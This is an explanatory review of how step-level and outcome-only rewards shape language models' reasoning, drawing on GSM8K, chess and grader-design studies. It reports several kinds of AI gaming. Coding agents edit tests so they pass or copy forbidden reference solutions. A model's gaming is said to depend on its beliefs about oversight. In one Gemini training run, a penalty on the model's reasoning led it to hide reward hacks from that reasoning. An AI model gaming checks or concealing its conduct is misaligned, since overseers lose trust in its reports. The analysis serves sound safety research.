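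Palandye and colleagues did train the writer, a very small model with half a billion parameters. They used GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, varying only the reward. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. They tested final answers on 1,319 problems and the validity of the reasoning on 45.

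| Weight on steps / final answer | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 53.75% | 40% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.30% | not reported |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.40% | not reported |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.10% | 60% |
| 1 / 0 | 63.73% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract says it produced more valid steps. The sample of 45 is small (22% is 10 answers), but the reward could explain the result. If three of four steps are correct, the share of correct steps is 0.75. Repeating two of the correct steps raises it to 5/6, or 0.83, and six steps are still within the limit for a four-step reference. The model trained only on steps did write the longest solutions and sometimes duplicated steps.

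This step reward is still a single number for the whole answer, so the experiment compares two objectives rather than two ways of timing the feedback. The same is true of Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which models with eight billion parameters choose chess moves. The researchers first trained each model on 10,000 synthetic analyses to write in a fixed format, listing candidate moves with a likely continuation and a chance of winning for each. This let a program compare every claim with a chess engine's output. In the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers rewarded one version for the final move and another for both the final move and correct claims. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

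| | Format training only | Reward for the move | Reward for the move and the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in the chance of winning (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Chosen move is the one its analysis rates highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

When rewarded only for the move, the model found the best move far more often, but its analysis got worse. In 28% of positions it chose a move that it had not rated highest in its own analysis. Checking the claims corrected this without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, where outcome-only training gave more correct answers but worse arithmetic in the steps.

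Their method also shifts weight during training toward the kinds of claim that the model gets wrong most often. Suppose the model scores 0.9 on identifying captures and 0.3 on predicting continuations. With a temperature of 0.5 (a parameter that controls how sharply the weights differ), captures get a weight of 0.23 and continuations 0.77. As the model gets better at predicting continuations, their weight falls. The model is therefore not maximising one fixed reward function.

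Step grades raised accuracy by ten percentage points for the very small model on arithmetic but hardly changed it for the larger model on chess. Palandye and colleagues suggest that dense feedback helps small models in particular, but the two experiments also differ in task, preparation and grader.

### What each kind of grading requires

The case for grading steps is strongest when success is rare. A model that gets nine steps right and one wrong learns more from being told which step failed than from a score of 0. Ren and Xie proved that if every step must succeed, learning from final results can take exponentially many runs. Step grades also matter when people intend to use the reasoning itself. Someone who reads a chess model's analysis to learn why it chose a move gets little help if the analysis favours a different move.

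Grading only the result takes less work than grading each step and leaves the model free to choose its method. If the final reward is a sum of hidden step rewards, learning from it doesn't require exponentially more data than learning from the step rewards themselves, provided the recorded runs cover the relevant states and actions. That condition is hard to meet for texts. A step grader can mistake an unfamiliar method for an error. For example, a reference solution might find the perimeter of a 20-by-15-foot room by adding the sides to get 35 and doubling the result. A student who doubles each side and adds 40 and 30 also gets 70 feet, but the student's first two calculations don't appear in the reference.

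*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that, with learned step graders, the way developers generate training data and the quality of the labels can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons.

Training on outcomes alone can teach a model some of what step labels are meant to teach. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that models from several families get better at judging individual steps after this training, as measured on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. The improvement was more stable in a model that already had a stronger tendency to check reasoning step by step, so the result depends partly on what the model could do before training.

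### Forbidden routes to a correct result

Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug and gets a score of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Its honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, so their expected score is 0.6. The agent can also edit the tests so that they always pass, which gives an expected score of 1. If four honest attempts in a group of five fail and the fifth attempt edits the tests, GRPO gives every token of the fifth an advantage of 2, including the tokens of the command that made the edit.

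The designer can solve this particular problem with a better final-outcome score, by running the submitted program against a clean copy of the tests. Other forbidden methods leave no trace in the submitted program. An agent that copies the reference solution from a folder it was told not to open can submit exactly the same program as an agent that worked out the fix, so no score based on the program alone can distinguish the two agents.

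A grader that reads the log of commands can penalize copying by deducting points from the final score if the agent opened the folder, without giving feedback after each command. If the grader catches the agent with probability q and deducts c, copying is worth 1 − qc. Honest work, worth 0.6, is better only if qc is above 0.4. With a 30% chance of detection, the deduction must be more than 1.33, so reducing the score from 1 to 0 is not enough.

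An agent's behavior may also depend on how it expects the grader to work. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's abilities and credit for partial success. An agent that behaves well under a capable grader may therefore behave worse under one it considers weak.

### Steps that become goals

Rewards for intermediate steps can make those steps worth more to the agent than the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even small rewards of this kind can be enough. In its example, the agent starts in a common state, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends there. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives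 a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. The agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer encourages progress by changing the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the final reward. Moving on now averages (0.01 · 1 + 0.01 · 100)/1.02, or about 0.99. Staying in the intermediate state forever earns the agent 1 per step, so it stays. Its average under the original reward is then −1, the worst possible.

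The same error can arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices. A person comparing two clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, while the standard model treats the choice as depending only on the sum of the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the value of the states they lead to, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their example, the agent then stays in the intermediate state permanently.

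They find a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed indefinitely at the top of a ladder it had to climb on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the learned reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, the therapist may keep repeating that exercise, because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward.

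Their theorem concerns one small environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the real goal only rarely and can return to a promising intermediate state any number of times. A text never returns to an earlier state, but a grader can still reward the same kind of step repeatedly, as with the duplicated calculations in Palandye and colleagues' experiment.

A designer can avoid this by rewarding changes in the chance of success instead of the chance itself. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. One possible next step leads straight to the correct answer. Another starts a rambling solution that takes three steps before the final answer, with a 0.6 chance of success after each step.

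| Reward for each step | Direct answer | Rambling answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the step | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.4 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.1 |

The chance of success after a step is called the step's Q-value, and the change in that chance from before the step is its advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a safe step reward, while Q-values can lead to a suboptimal policy. If the advantages come from a policy μ, their expected sum under another policy π is J(π) − J(μ), the difference between the two policies' expected returns. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so rewarding advantages doesn't change the ranking of policies. For a text, the advantages add up to the final score minus the initial chance of success, like the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues.

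*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition under which step rewards preserve the goal. After every history, any action that maximises the expected total of the remaining step rewards must also maximise the expected final outcome. A grader can therefore misjudge individual steps harmlessly, as long as the actions with the highest expected totals are still the right ones. In practice, developers have to estimate the advantages. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

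### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Grading a model's reasoning also risks teaching the model to leave its misconduct out of that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

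The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the same period (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). If the number of hacks rose in the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, so the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

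This was a small run, separate from the training of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

The coding agent example shows why such a penalty can backfire. Suppose the grader deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions editing the tests. An agent that edits them and writes about it now gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 for honest work. An agent that edits them silently still gets 1, so silent cheating remains the best policy.

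Kim and colleagues also grade written reasoning when they reward a chess model, but they check its claims against an engine's analysis of the position, so leaving out an awkward fact does not make a false claim correct. Their checks do not show whether the model used the written reasoning to choose its move.
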